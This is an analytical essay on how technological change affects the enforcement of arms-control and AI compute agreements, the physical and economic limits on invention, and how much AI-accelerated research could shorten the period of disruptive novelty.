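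Coe and Vaynman use Iraq between 1990 and 2003 to illustrate the problem. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had concealed those programmes and also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear inspectors even with no weapons to hide.

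The theory is less good at explaining how long agreements last. Britain and the United States could watch Japan's fleet about as well in 1934 as in 1922, but Japan left the naval treaty anyway. Governments may also misjudge how dangerous inspection is. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they decided that their generals were hiding incompetence rather than military secrets. Domestic politics may therefore matter more than Coe and Vaynman allow.

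### Inventions that help the enforcer

During the Cold War, inventions helped both the enforcement and the evasion of arms control. Talks on freezing the number of nuclear missiles failed in 1964. Spy satellites then improved enough for each superpower to count the other's fixed missile silos without sending inspectors, and the two agreed on limits in 1972. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers escaped the satellites because crews could move them at night. For the 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators proposed a sensor at a factory's exit. It made inspection more effective and less dangerous because it could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

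Surveillance of whole populations has also become cheaper. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, but they could listen to only a small share of what people said. AI systems can transcribe and search conversations at very little cost, so a government that uses them needs far fewer officers.

AI might also uphold treaties. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty between them. Each would have to verify that the other's systems really had this aim. Researchers cannot yet do this reliably, because they don't understand well enough how an AI system's internal workings produce its behaviour. If they could, a trusted AI inspector might examine everything in a country and report only whether it was complying, which would largely remove the conflict between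 transparency and security. Similar systems could enforce a constitution within one country.

### Limits on computing power

Several governments already restrict access to advanced AI chips, and some researchers want much stricter limits. AI chips share some of the features that made battleships easy to count. A few factories make nearly all of the best ones, and most of those end up in large data centres. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers an international agreement that would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and gather all sizeable groups of chips into monitored sites. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of more advanced AI.

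Better algorithms weaken such a limit because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example at the low end, in which a model that took 10,000 chips to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 of the same chips two years later. If that trend continued, the number would fall from 10,000 to ten in a little over six years, or in about 20 months at the highest estimate. Inspectors can find a building that holds 10,000 chips, but they would struggle to find ten, which would fit in a cupboard.

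It is unclear how much small developers benefit from this progress. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer whose budget grows exponentially with one who spends a constant $1,000. In this model, extra computation brings diminishing returns while algorithms and chips improve for both developers, so the large one eventually has only a narrow advantage. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency has recently improved by factors in the tens of thousands for developers who train at very large scale, and by far less for small ones. If that pattern continues, someone with ten hidden chips will catch up much more slowly than the average rate suggests. Limits on chips might also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier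 AI Models* (2025) points out.

A limit on training also misses ways of making an existing model more capable. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers can let a finished model work on each problem for longer, which requires no additional training. They can fine-tune an existing model, usually with less than 1% of the computation used in its original training. They can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

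A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation has become common in Chinese industry (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one early project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 training examples for a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Once an expensive American system has answered a hard question, Chinese developers can reuse the answer, which in effect gives them some of the benefit of chips that the United States will not sell them.

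A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it is only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and neither gave figures that would settle the question. American companies could widen the gap by controlling who uses their models if distillation is the main cause, but such controls would achieve much less if Chinese developers have mostly found better methods of their own.

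*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between closed models and those anyone can download by finding the date on which a publicly available closed model first matched each downloadable model's benchmark score. On December 3, 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap at about four months. These comparisons leave out models that companies keep private, so the true gap may be longer.

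A lead of three or four months gives an enforcer little time. Once people have downloaded a model, no authority can recall every copy. Training a leading model may take 10,000 chips or more, but running it takes only a few. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of a dangerous model would be far easier than containing one afterwards. Barnett also judges that governments could win back trust in a compromised monitoring system but could hardly make people forget a better algorithm.

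Enforcers have some possible responses. Barnett suggests lowering the number of chips that people may keep without monitoring, and asking internet providers to look for the traffic patterns of training runs spread across many sites. Tracking devices built into chips could report the chips' locations. Most of these measures would mean watching more people more closely, which would make the agreement less acceptable.

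### Inventions that would demand stronger enforcement

In 2019 Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which suggests that some future invention might make much stronger enforcement necessary for survival. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

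Under this condition, states have only a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has only a limited ability to solve problems that need global cooperation, and people have very diverse motives. A few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. If one person in ten million were like this, there would be about 800 of them worldwide. That is tolerable as long as mass destruction requires a large organization. If nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from household materials, civilization could hardly have survived without very close surveillance of everyone.

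The hypothesis does not imply that governments should set up such surveillance now. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that Bostrom considered mass surveillance necessary only if certain inventions appeared. On Bostrom's view, the less probable the hypothesis, the weaker the case for surveillance. He also discussed its dangers. The most obvious is that a system able to stop every would-be mass murderer could probably stop every political opponent too.

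In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that invention is not much like drawing balls at random from an urn, because engineers build each technology out of earlier ones. Researchers could therefore map the technologies that known physics allows, find the dangerous ones in advance and steer development away from them. This might reduce the need for surveillance. Ćirković presents the idea as an addition to Bostrom's proposals.

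Bostrom could reply that a map of dangerous technologies does not stop anyone from developing them. If such a technology were cheap, someone would still have to stop every laboratory in every country from developing it, which the semi-anarchic condition makes difficult. Publishing the map might even help the people it was meant to stop. Ćirković also acknowledges that mapping could count as the extra risk assessment that Bostrom already recommends.

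The map might also have gaps where it mattered most. Nielsen notes that an atomic bomb works by bringing together two inert pieces of metal, which seems absurd to anyone who does not know the physics, and that almost nobody suspected this was possible a few decades before the bomb was built. Mapping would probably work best for technologies close to those we already have. Nielsen adds that the order of discovery matters, since a missile is less dangerous if an effective shield against it already exists. Mapping could still help us build such defences first.

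### When no new evasions remain

At technological maturity, there would be no new technologies left to discover. An enforcer could then list every way of reaching a forbidden result, name every form of that result in the rule, and design monitoring against every method of concealment. It would not have to rewrite the rule each time someone found a new method, or keep forces in reserve against weapons that nobody had imagined. Forethought's essay adds that advanced AI would predict events much better, so people in power would be less likely to lose it through a mistake.

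An enforcer could try to get some of these benefits earlier by restricting research. Barnett's agreement would restrict work on more efficient AI training, and governments might check compliance by interviewing researchers regularly. But the restriction would be much harder to enforce once AI systems could do the research, since there would be few human researchers to interview.

The end of invention would not by itself make enforcement effective. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the chance of arming successfully, the cost of trying and the chance of detection would no longer change with technology, but they might settle at values that favour cheating. If mature technology made hiding much easier than finding, evaders would keep that advantage, and enforcers could no longer hope for an invention as helpful as the spy satellite. Enforcement would also depend on whether mature technology favoured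 attack or defence, because an enforcer that detects a violation must still be able to punish it. A state strong enough to ignore the punishment can withdraw from the agreement, as Japan did in 1934.

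## Whether invention runs out

Rulers and inspectors can stop preparing for new inventions only if the important ones run out. The usual reason for expecting them to run out is the technological completion conjecture from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), which holds that unless research effectively ceases, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology is possible here if physical laws and the available materials allow it. Bostrom counts institutions and procedures as technology, so the conjecture covers new ways to organize an army as well as new weapons.

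Bostrom argues that neglected goals get easier to reach as general knowledge and instruments improve. Reading the first human genome took an international project about 13 years and nearly $3 billion, but a laboratory can now read one in a few days for a few hundred dollars. Which capabilities come first depends on what governments and companies fund, but if Bostrom is right, their choices make little difference to which capabilities people eventually have.

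Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. First, some possible capability might be so hard to develop that even endless effort would not achieve it. For example, there are about 10³⁹⁰ possible proteins that are 300 amino acids long. One of them might cure a disease that nothing else can, but laboratories could only ever test a tiny fraction of them. Second, researchers might never develop the only technology that leads to some capability, even though they could. It might take a century of expensive work with no results until the end, or every government might forbid it.

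Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no date, and it concerns basic capabilities rather than individual inventions. Scribes could already copy texts before Gutenberg, so cheap printing might not count as a new basic capability. A civilization could therefore have every important basic capability and still have disruptive inventions left to find.

### Ceilings, designs and surprises

People who say that invention will run out may mean that no engine, chip or signal can exceed some maximum performance, that only a finite number of useful designs exist, or that disruptive inventions will stop appearing. Only an end to disruptive inventions would make established powers safe from invention, and it does not follow from the existence of performance limits.

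The board game Go has fixed rules, a fixed board and about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. People had played it for more than two thousand years when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, partly with a move that some professional commentators first took for a mistake. Professionals then changed their openings. The game's fixed limits still left room for new strategies that could upset the best players in the world.

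The same thing has happened with communication. People have sent messages by radio since the 1890s, and radio signals travel at the speed of light, which nothing can exceed. Later inventions could not get a message across an ocean appreciably sooner, but television, the internet and encrypted phones still changed who could persuade whom and who could hide from whom.

A ceiling may also apply to only one way of doing something. Nitroglycerin, first made in 1847, releases about as much energy per kilogram as modern military explosives, so chemical explosives came close to their maximum very early. A general in 1930 who concluded from this that bombs could not get much more powerful would have been wrong, because complete fission of a kilogram of uranium releases roughly 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT.

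Surprises could also end while performance was still improving. If every advance were small and all rivals could copy it, weapons might improve for centuries without unseating anyone, much as they did among Europe's major monarchs.

### The limits that physics sets

Some technologies are already close to their physical limits. A signal in an ordinary optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the best possible cable would be only 50% faster. A power station that burns fuel to drive an engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*c/*T*h of the heat into work, where *T*h is the temperature of the hot gas and *T*c that of the surroundings, both measured from absolute zero. With gas at 1,600°C and surroundings at 15°C, the maximum is about 85%. The best gas-fired stations reach about 64%, so at those temperatures invention could increase the electricity produced from the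 same fuel by at most a third.

Computing has much more room to improve. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the most that a one-kilogram computer could do. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* takes at least π*ħ*/2*E* to change from one state to a clearly different one, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. With a volume of one litre, it could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

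This computer would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors alone would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off. Lloyd says that nobody may ever reach such limits. He also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with each atomic nucleus storing one bit, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

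The amount of computation a whole civilization can ever do is also limited. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so anything beyond a certain distance recedes too fast for its light ever to reach us. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), the physicists Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilization that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into energy and beam it home. It could collect only about a sixty-fourth of the energy now within that distance. The expansion also sets a minimum temperature, below which computers would need constant refrigeration. Krauss and Starkman conclude that a civilization could process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in its entire future.

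In "Universal Limits on Computation", Krauss and Starkman infer that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, cannot continue for more than 600 years. At 18 months per doubling, computing power would double 400 times in 600 years, growing by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰. The result depends on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as it seems to be doing now. An error of a factor of a million in the estimate of the total computation possible would change the date by only about 30 years, the time needed for 20 doublings.

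### How far an AI chip is from its limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Today's chips use far more energy than this. According to NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Vera Rubin chips can perform 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second on four-bit numbers. That averages 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation across the whole site. If each operation had to erase just one bit, this would be about 25 million times Landauer's minimum. Since 2²⁵ is about 34 million, energy efficiency could double nearly 25 more times before reaching that minimum. The result is almost the same for NVIDIA's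 earlier Blackwell Ultra chip by itself, which draws up to 1,400 watts for 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

But one erased bit per operation is far too few. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) starts from a circuit that multiplies two four-bit numbers. The circuit needs about 300 transistors, and roughly a tenth of them switch at any one time, so a chip with very little overhead would switch about 30 per operation. Control circuits and other overhead could raise this to 3,000. If each switch erases a bit, the remaining improvement in energy efficiency shrinks to between 13 and 20 doublings.

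Each switch also needs more than Landauer's minimum, because random thermal motion would keep flipping a switch that used so little. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical floor for reliable logic at about 100 *kT*, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is over 140 times Landauer's minimum. Chips also use energy to charge the wires that carry data, and the wires may already use more than the transistors do. Making transistors smaller does not help much, because the energy needed to charge a given length of wire at a given voltage has barely changed in over a decade. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for transistors and wires combined is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

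| Assumption about each four-bit operation | Least energy (joules) | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| Erases 1 bit at Landauer's minimum | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 24.6 |
| Erases 30 bits at Landauer's minimum | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 19.7 |
| Erases 3,000 bits at Landauer's minimum | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 13.0 |
| Switches 30 transistors at the reliability floor | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 12.5 |
| Switches 3,000 transistors at the reliability floor | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.8 |
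| Central estimate of Ho and colleagues, including wires | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8.4 |

The central estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five in either direction, or a little over two doublings. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware has recently become roughly 40% more efficient each year, or doubled in efficiency about every two years. At that pace, 8.4 doublings would take about 17 years and 24.6 would take about 50, not counting any help from AI in designing chips.

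Part of the recent gain has come from using less precise numbers, and gains from that source will soon end. The same Vera Rubin site performs 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and nearly nine times as many on four-bit numbers. Designers can still go from four bits to two or one, but one bit is the minimum.

Other designs might get past the limits of ordinary chips, including analog circuits, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory, all of which Ho and colleagues leave out. Neural networks tolerate some errors, so they could also run on less energy than reliable logic requires. Cooling a chip lowers Landauer's minimum but does not help on Earth, since even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the cooling saved. A computer that could shed its heat into deep space, at about 3 kelvin, would lower the minimum by a factor of 100, allowing between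 six and seven more doublings of energy efficiency.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum applies only when a computer loses information. An ordinary AND gate has two inputs and outputs a 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs a 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so information is lost and the gate must release heat. A reversible gate has extra outputs, so the inputs can always be worked out. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation with reversible steps alone. It could copy out the answer and then run the steps backwards to clear its intermediate results without erasing information.

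In principle, then, there is no minimum energy per operation. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made test chips that return much of their switching energy to the power supply instead of releasing it as heat. But *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing such circuits, reports that they need extra lines and steps and trade speed for energy at roughly one for one. A chip that used a tenth of the energy per operation would run at about a tenth of the speed, so its owner would have to buy about ten times as many chips to do the same work in the same time.

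Some designs could come close to Landauer's minimum without being fully reversible. *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (Herr 2025) models a superconducting circuit that would use about seven times the minimum. But such circuits work only a few degrees above absolute zero, and real refrigerators use far more energy than ideal ones.

Reversible computing greatly raises the limit on computation but doesn't remove it, because Lloyd's limit on speed applies to reversible machines too. Machines that aren't reversible would reach the energy limit long before they reached Lloyd's limits. A kilogram of matter that performed 10⁴⁰ operations a second at room temperature, and erased one bit each time, would give off about 3 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat, more than 150 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So nobody knows to within many orders of magnitude how efficient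 computers will eventually become, though physicists have good reason to think there is some limit.

Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that engineers have got around several supposed limits. Markov adds that difficulties with new technologies may be signs of limits nobody has identified yet, so the known limits could be too high or too low.

### More researchers for each improvement

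Progress may slow well before it reaches any ceiling. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the rate of improvement as the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. They find that research effort has risen substantially across many industries, products and firms, while research productivity has fallen sharply. Doubling a chip's transistor density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That increase came over roughly 20 doublings, so each took about 15% more researchers than the one before.

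This implies that invention would slow down but not stop, though physical limits might eventually end it. Suppose that energy efficiency followed the same pattern and that the next doubling took two years. With enough new researchers to keep up the pace, 25 doublings would take 50 years. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last, and 25 of them would take more than 400 years.

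Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* note on an early version of the paper questions why steady percentage growth should be the standard. The objection has some force, because each doubling of a chip's density adds as many transistors as all the earlier doublings combined, and a researcher today adds far more transistors than one in 1971 did. For contests over power, though, percentages are probably the better measure. In Hoffman's model of war, a ruler's chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two sides' resources, so a twofold advantage helps a rich ruler as much as a poor one.

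The findings of Bloom and colleagues are weaker evidence on whether disruptive inventions are getting rarer, because they measure gains in productivity. A 1% increase in crop yield counts in their data but doesn't destabilize a society, while a new encryption method may barely affect productivity and still stop police from reading the messages they intercept.

### Recombining old ideas

Many inventions combine things that already exist. Gutenberg's press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, and if every pair produced a new idea, there would be 55 ideas and 1,485 pairs. A chemist who could include or leave out each of 266 ingredients could make more mixtures than there are atoms in the observable universe.

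In 1998, the economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on this idea. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) explains that in his model the number of possible combinations soon stops mattering, because it grows so much faster than anyone's ability to evaluate them. Growth then depends on how many ideas people can process. On this view, progress need never stop because ideas run out, but it could slow if there are too few people or machines to try them.

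Patents give this picture some support. According to research that Jones cites, half of US patents in the 1800s combined earlier technologies in a new way, and more than three-quarters have done so in recent decades. New patents still use more than 80% of all the technologies ever developed. But most combinations are useless. When Paul Romer, another economist, presented such calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

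Jones's own model accounts for this objection. Each combination, or recipe, has a randomly drawn productivity, and people use only the best recipe found so far. After *K* draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in *K*, just as today has a 1 in *K* chance of being the hottest of *K* similar days. This is true for any distribution of productivity, even one with a ceiling. The distribution's shape determines how much each record adds. The best of *K* recipes tends to lie near the level that only one recipe in *K* exceeds, so progress depends on how quickly better recipes become rare.

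Applying Jones's result to five distributions gives very different futures. The last column assumes that the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage each year and that researchers evaluate every combination.

| How quickly better recipes become rare | Gain in the best recipe as trials go from a million to a trillion | Long-run progress with combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (Pareto, with exponent 2) | 1,000 times better | Explodes |
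| Faster (exponential) | Twice as good | Steady percentage growth |
| Faster still (normal) | About 1.4 times as good | Steady growth at half that rate |
| Very fast (Gompertz) | About 1.25 times as good | Equal additions, so percentage growth fades |
| Fixed ceiling (uniform) | Better by one part in a million | Practically stops |

The bottom row shows that discoveries can continue after they stop being important. On average, a million trials produce about 14 records and a trillion produce about 28, with or without a ceiling. Under the fixed ceiling in the table, the last 14 records would together improve the best recipe by only about a millionth. Researchers would still be announcing discoveries, but no government would have reason to care about improvements that small.

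Jones thinks the real distribution lies in the middle of the table. If very good recipes were fairly common, as in the top row, a constant number of valuable new ideas each year would sustain steady growth. If they become rare more quickly, that number has to keep rising. The yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen over time, which fits the second case. This evidence is not very strong, because patent counts also depend on the law and on what companies find worth protecting. In the model, steady growth also requires a growing number of researchers. A fixed number would keep adding ingredients, but by a smaller percentage each year. AI might supply the additional researchers even if the human population stopped growing.

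We cannot tell from past inventions what the rest of the distribution looks like. The same history could have come from a distribution with no ceiling or from one whose ceiling is a thousand times higher than today's best recipe. We have separate reasons to expect a ceiling on something physical, such as the energy efficiency of an ordinary chip. It is harder to say what would limit methods of persuading people or hiding from the police.

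### Whether novelty could be inexhaustible

The physicist David Deutsch is the best-known defender of unlimited progress. His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, if they have the right knowledge. This is close to Bostrom's conjecture, but Deutsch, unlike Bostrom, concludes that the growth of knowledge need never end, because he thinks every solution raises new problems. He also argues that nobody can predict the content of knowledge that does not yet exist, because predicting it would mean already having it.

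If he is right about prediction, nobody could confirm that the last important invention had been made. A government might go ten thousand years without a technological surprise and still not know whether another was coming. It would have to rely on general arguments from physics, or on its record of finding nothing.

Mathematics is the clearest case of a subject that can't be exhausted. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms a computer could list settles every question of arithmetic, so mathematicians will never run out of unanswered questions. Some of the answers could affect who holds power. For example, a fast way for ordinary computers to factor large numbers would break much of today's encryption. But there may be no such method, and most theorems have no effect on who governs.

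A combinatorial version of the argument does not need infinity. Krauss and Starkman calculate that a civilization could process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in total, or about 2³⁹⁹. Even at one bit per design, it could not check every design with a 400-bit description, which is about 50 characters of ordinary text. It could not list every position in Go either. The physical limits on computing therefore guarantee that almost all possible designs will never be examined.

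A civilization therefore could not finish inventing by trying everything. This does not show that important surprises must remain, because engineers rarely search blindly. Someone who understands thermodynamics can rule out whole classes of engine without building any. The completion conjecture is plausible to the extent that useful designs follow from a modest number of principles, and less plausible where a design works for no general reason and has to be found by chance, as with the hypothetical protein.

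The strongest challenge to known limits is that our physics may be incomplete. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, the writer Magnus Vinding replies that people would presumably discover any hidden potential eventually, and would then probably exhaust that too. New physics would move the limits further away without removing them. Vinding thinks the claim that technology has no fundamental limits at all goes further and is less well grounded. He adds that if present physics is roughly right, humanity could reach the final level of information processing within about 250 years at current rates of growth.

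This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that ceilings exist, but a weaker one to someone who expects more surprises, because discovering new physics could itself be hugely disruptive. Fission moved the limit on explosives, and by 1945 it had also changed which countries could threaten which. Vinding is right that such discoveries will run out if only a few remain, but if there are endlessly many, the surprises would never stop, even though each discovery could have its own limits. No one knows how many remain, though a few seems more likely, since physicists already have well-tested theories of ordinary matter at everyday energies.

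### What the evidence supports

The claim that performance has limits has by far the best support. It follows from well-tested physics and would hold even if the numbers were far off. It is best established for signals, engines and chips that erase information, and less definite for reversible computers.

The number of useful designs is very likely finite for any civilization with finite energy and memory, but it is far too large for anyone to work through. A finite number of designs also would not guarantee a stable order. Bostrom points out that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either settle into one of them or start repeating itself. A world that repeated itself could keep replacing its rulers forever, even if nobody had any new ideas.

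The political argument depends on the claim that disruptive surprises stop, which is also the claim with the weakest support. Performance ceilings support part of it. Many inventions shift the odds in an existing contest by making ships faster or chips more efficient, and these must become less important as performance nears its maximum. Inventions that change what a contest is about are harder to rule out. Some exploit a newly discovered phenomenon, and these may well be getting rare. Fission, discovered in 1938, was arguably the last such phenomenon to produce a wholly new class of weapon. Others recombine familiar parts. The small drones that have destroyed many tanks in Ukraine since 2022 consist of cheap motors, cameras, radios and explosives, all of which existed long before the war.

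A civilization with mature technology would have studied such combinations far more thoroughly than any army has so far, and would probably have found most of the important ones. We can therefore reasonably expect disruptive inventions to become rarer and smaller in their effects, and perhaps to stop mattering to a power that is strong enough. But this expectation rests on a judgement about how useful designs are distributed, which no law of physics settles.

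## How far AI would shorten the period of disruptive novelty

Disruptive inventions may eventually become rare, but at the present pace of research that could take thousands of years. How much sooner it would happen with AI depends on how much is left to invent and how fast research can go. Both are unknown, but a simple model shows how they combine.

### A model of the time left

A progress-year is the technological progress that the world makes in one calendar year at the pace before transformative AI. If *N* progress-years of disruptive invention remain and AI makes research *s* times faster, the period of disruptive novelty lasts *N*/*s* years. For example, 1,000 progress-years would take a century if research ran ten times faster.

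The speed-up would probably grow as AI improved. Suppose that it starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate *g*. After *T* years, the world has made (*e*ᵍᵀ − 1)/*g* progress-years. Setting this equal to *N* gives the length of the period:

*T* = ln(1 + *gN*)/*g*.

If the speed-up doubles every year, *g* is about 0.7. The first 1,000 progress-years then take about 9 years, and the first 10,000 take about 13. The other 9,000 take so little time because by then research is running at about 700 times its old speed, and its speed is still doubling every year.

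The doubling would presumably stop at some point. If research can never run more than ten times faster, perhaps because experiments take time, the speed-up reaches this cap after a little over three years, when the world has made only 13 of the 1,000 progress-years. The other 987 take almost a century. The table gives the length of the period in calendar years for several caps, assuming the speed-up doubles every year until it reaches the cap. All the figures are illustrative.

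| Progress-years left | No cap | 1,000-fold cap | 100-fold cap | Tenfold cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 9 | 15 | 102 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 19 | 105 | 1,002 |

The size of the stock matters a lot only when the cap on research speed is low. Without a cap, someone who thought that 1,000 progress-years remained when the true figure was 10,000 would be wrong about the end of the period by only about three years. A tenfold cap, however, stretches 1,000 progress-years from 9 calendar years to 102. Knowing what limits the speed of research is therefore more useful for predicting when the period will end than knowing how many inventions are left.

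That is fortunate, because we know the size of the stock only roughly. At the recent pace, ordinary AI chips would reach their energy limits in roughly 17 to 50 years, and Krauss and Starkman's limit on all computing is at most 600 years away. Other fields, such as biology, could have much further to go.

### Diminishing returns to research

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the most detailed argument for a large speed-up. They think AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that in early 2025 the amount of research AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year, because running a model of a given ability was becoming ten times cheaper each year while the supply of chips for running models grew 2.5-fold. AI's contribution was still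 small then, but once it matches the human contribution, total research effort will start to grow at roughly AI's rate.

Progress would grow much less than research effort, for two reasons. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse represent both effects in an equation from growth economics:

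growth rate of technology = *k* × *S*⁰·⁷⁵ ÷ *A*²·⁴,

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *k* is a constant. The first exponent means that 100 times as much effort makes progress only about 30 times faster. The second, which they take from Bloom and colleagues, means that each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces progress less than a fifth as fast.

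With these values, research effort has to grow by 4% a year just to keep progress steady. To make progress ten times faster, effort must first jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40% a year, because harder problems also arrive ten times faster. Over a decade, effort would increase about 600-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more growth. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. Under the equation, that would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

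The equation also shows that a doubling speed-up is an extreme assumption. Because of diminishing returns, the speed-up settles at a fixed level if research effort grows by a constant percentage each year. Fivefold growth each year eventually makes progress about 40 times faster, and 25-fold growth makes it only about 80 times faster. For the speed-up to keep doubling, effort would have to grow by a larger percentage every year. With fivefold growth, 1,000 progress-years would take about 28 years, instead of 9 with a doubling speed-up, and by the end research effort would be more than 10¹⁹ times its starting level.

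If the stock of undiscovered inventions were much larger, nobody could use it up in this way. Keeping progress steady for 10,000 progress-years, with each one taking 4% more effort than the last, would require about 10¹⁷⁰ times today's research effort, which is far beyond Krauss and Starkman's limit on computing. Progress would slow to almost nothing while many inventions remained undiscovered. An established power would be nearly as secure as if inventions had run out, because nobody could muster the effort needed to find the rest.

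However, the second exponent comes from US productivity between 1930 and 2015, and a pattern from 85 years may not hold for thousands of years. It may not describe disruptive inventions well either, because some, like small armed drones, take little research.

### AI that improves AI

Research effort could grow faster still if AI systems improved AI. Forethought's paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models what happens after an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but no more chips to run experiments on, so software progress speeds up by a factor of less than 900. The paper uses surveys of AI researchers and rough modelling to estimate an initial speed-up of between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

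Whether progress then speeds up further depends on *r*, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the labour spent improving it. If *r* is greater than 1, better software supplies enough extra labour to make each doubling come sooner than the last, and if it is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. The paper's range for *r* is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Running the model with different values gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years. Thirty years of progress in one year would probably require a completely new kind of AI.

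These estimates leave out any growth in the number of chips, which would add to the speed-up. They also assume that the company never pauses for safety checks. The paper describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose exact numbers deserve little confidence.

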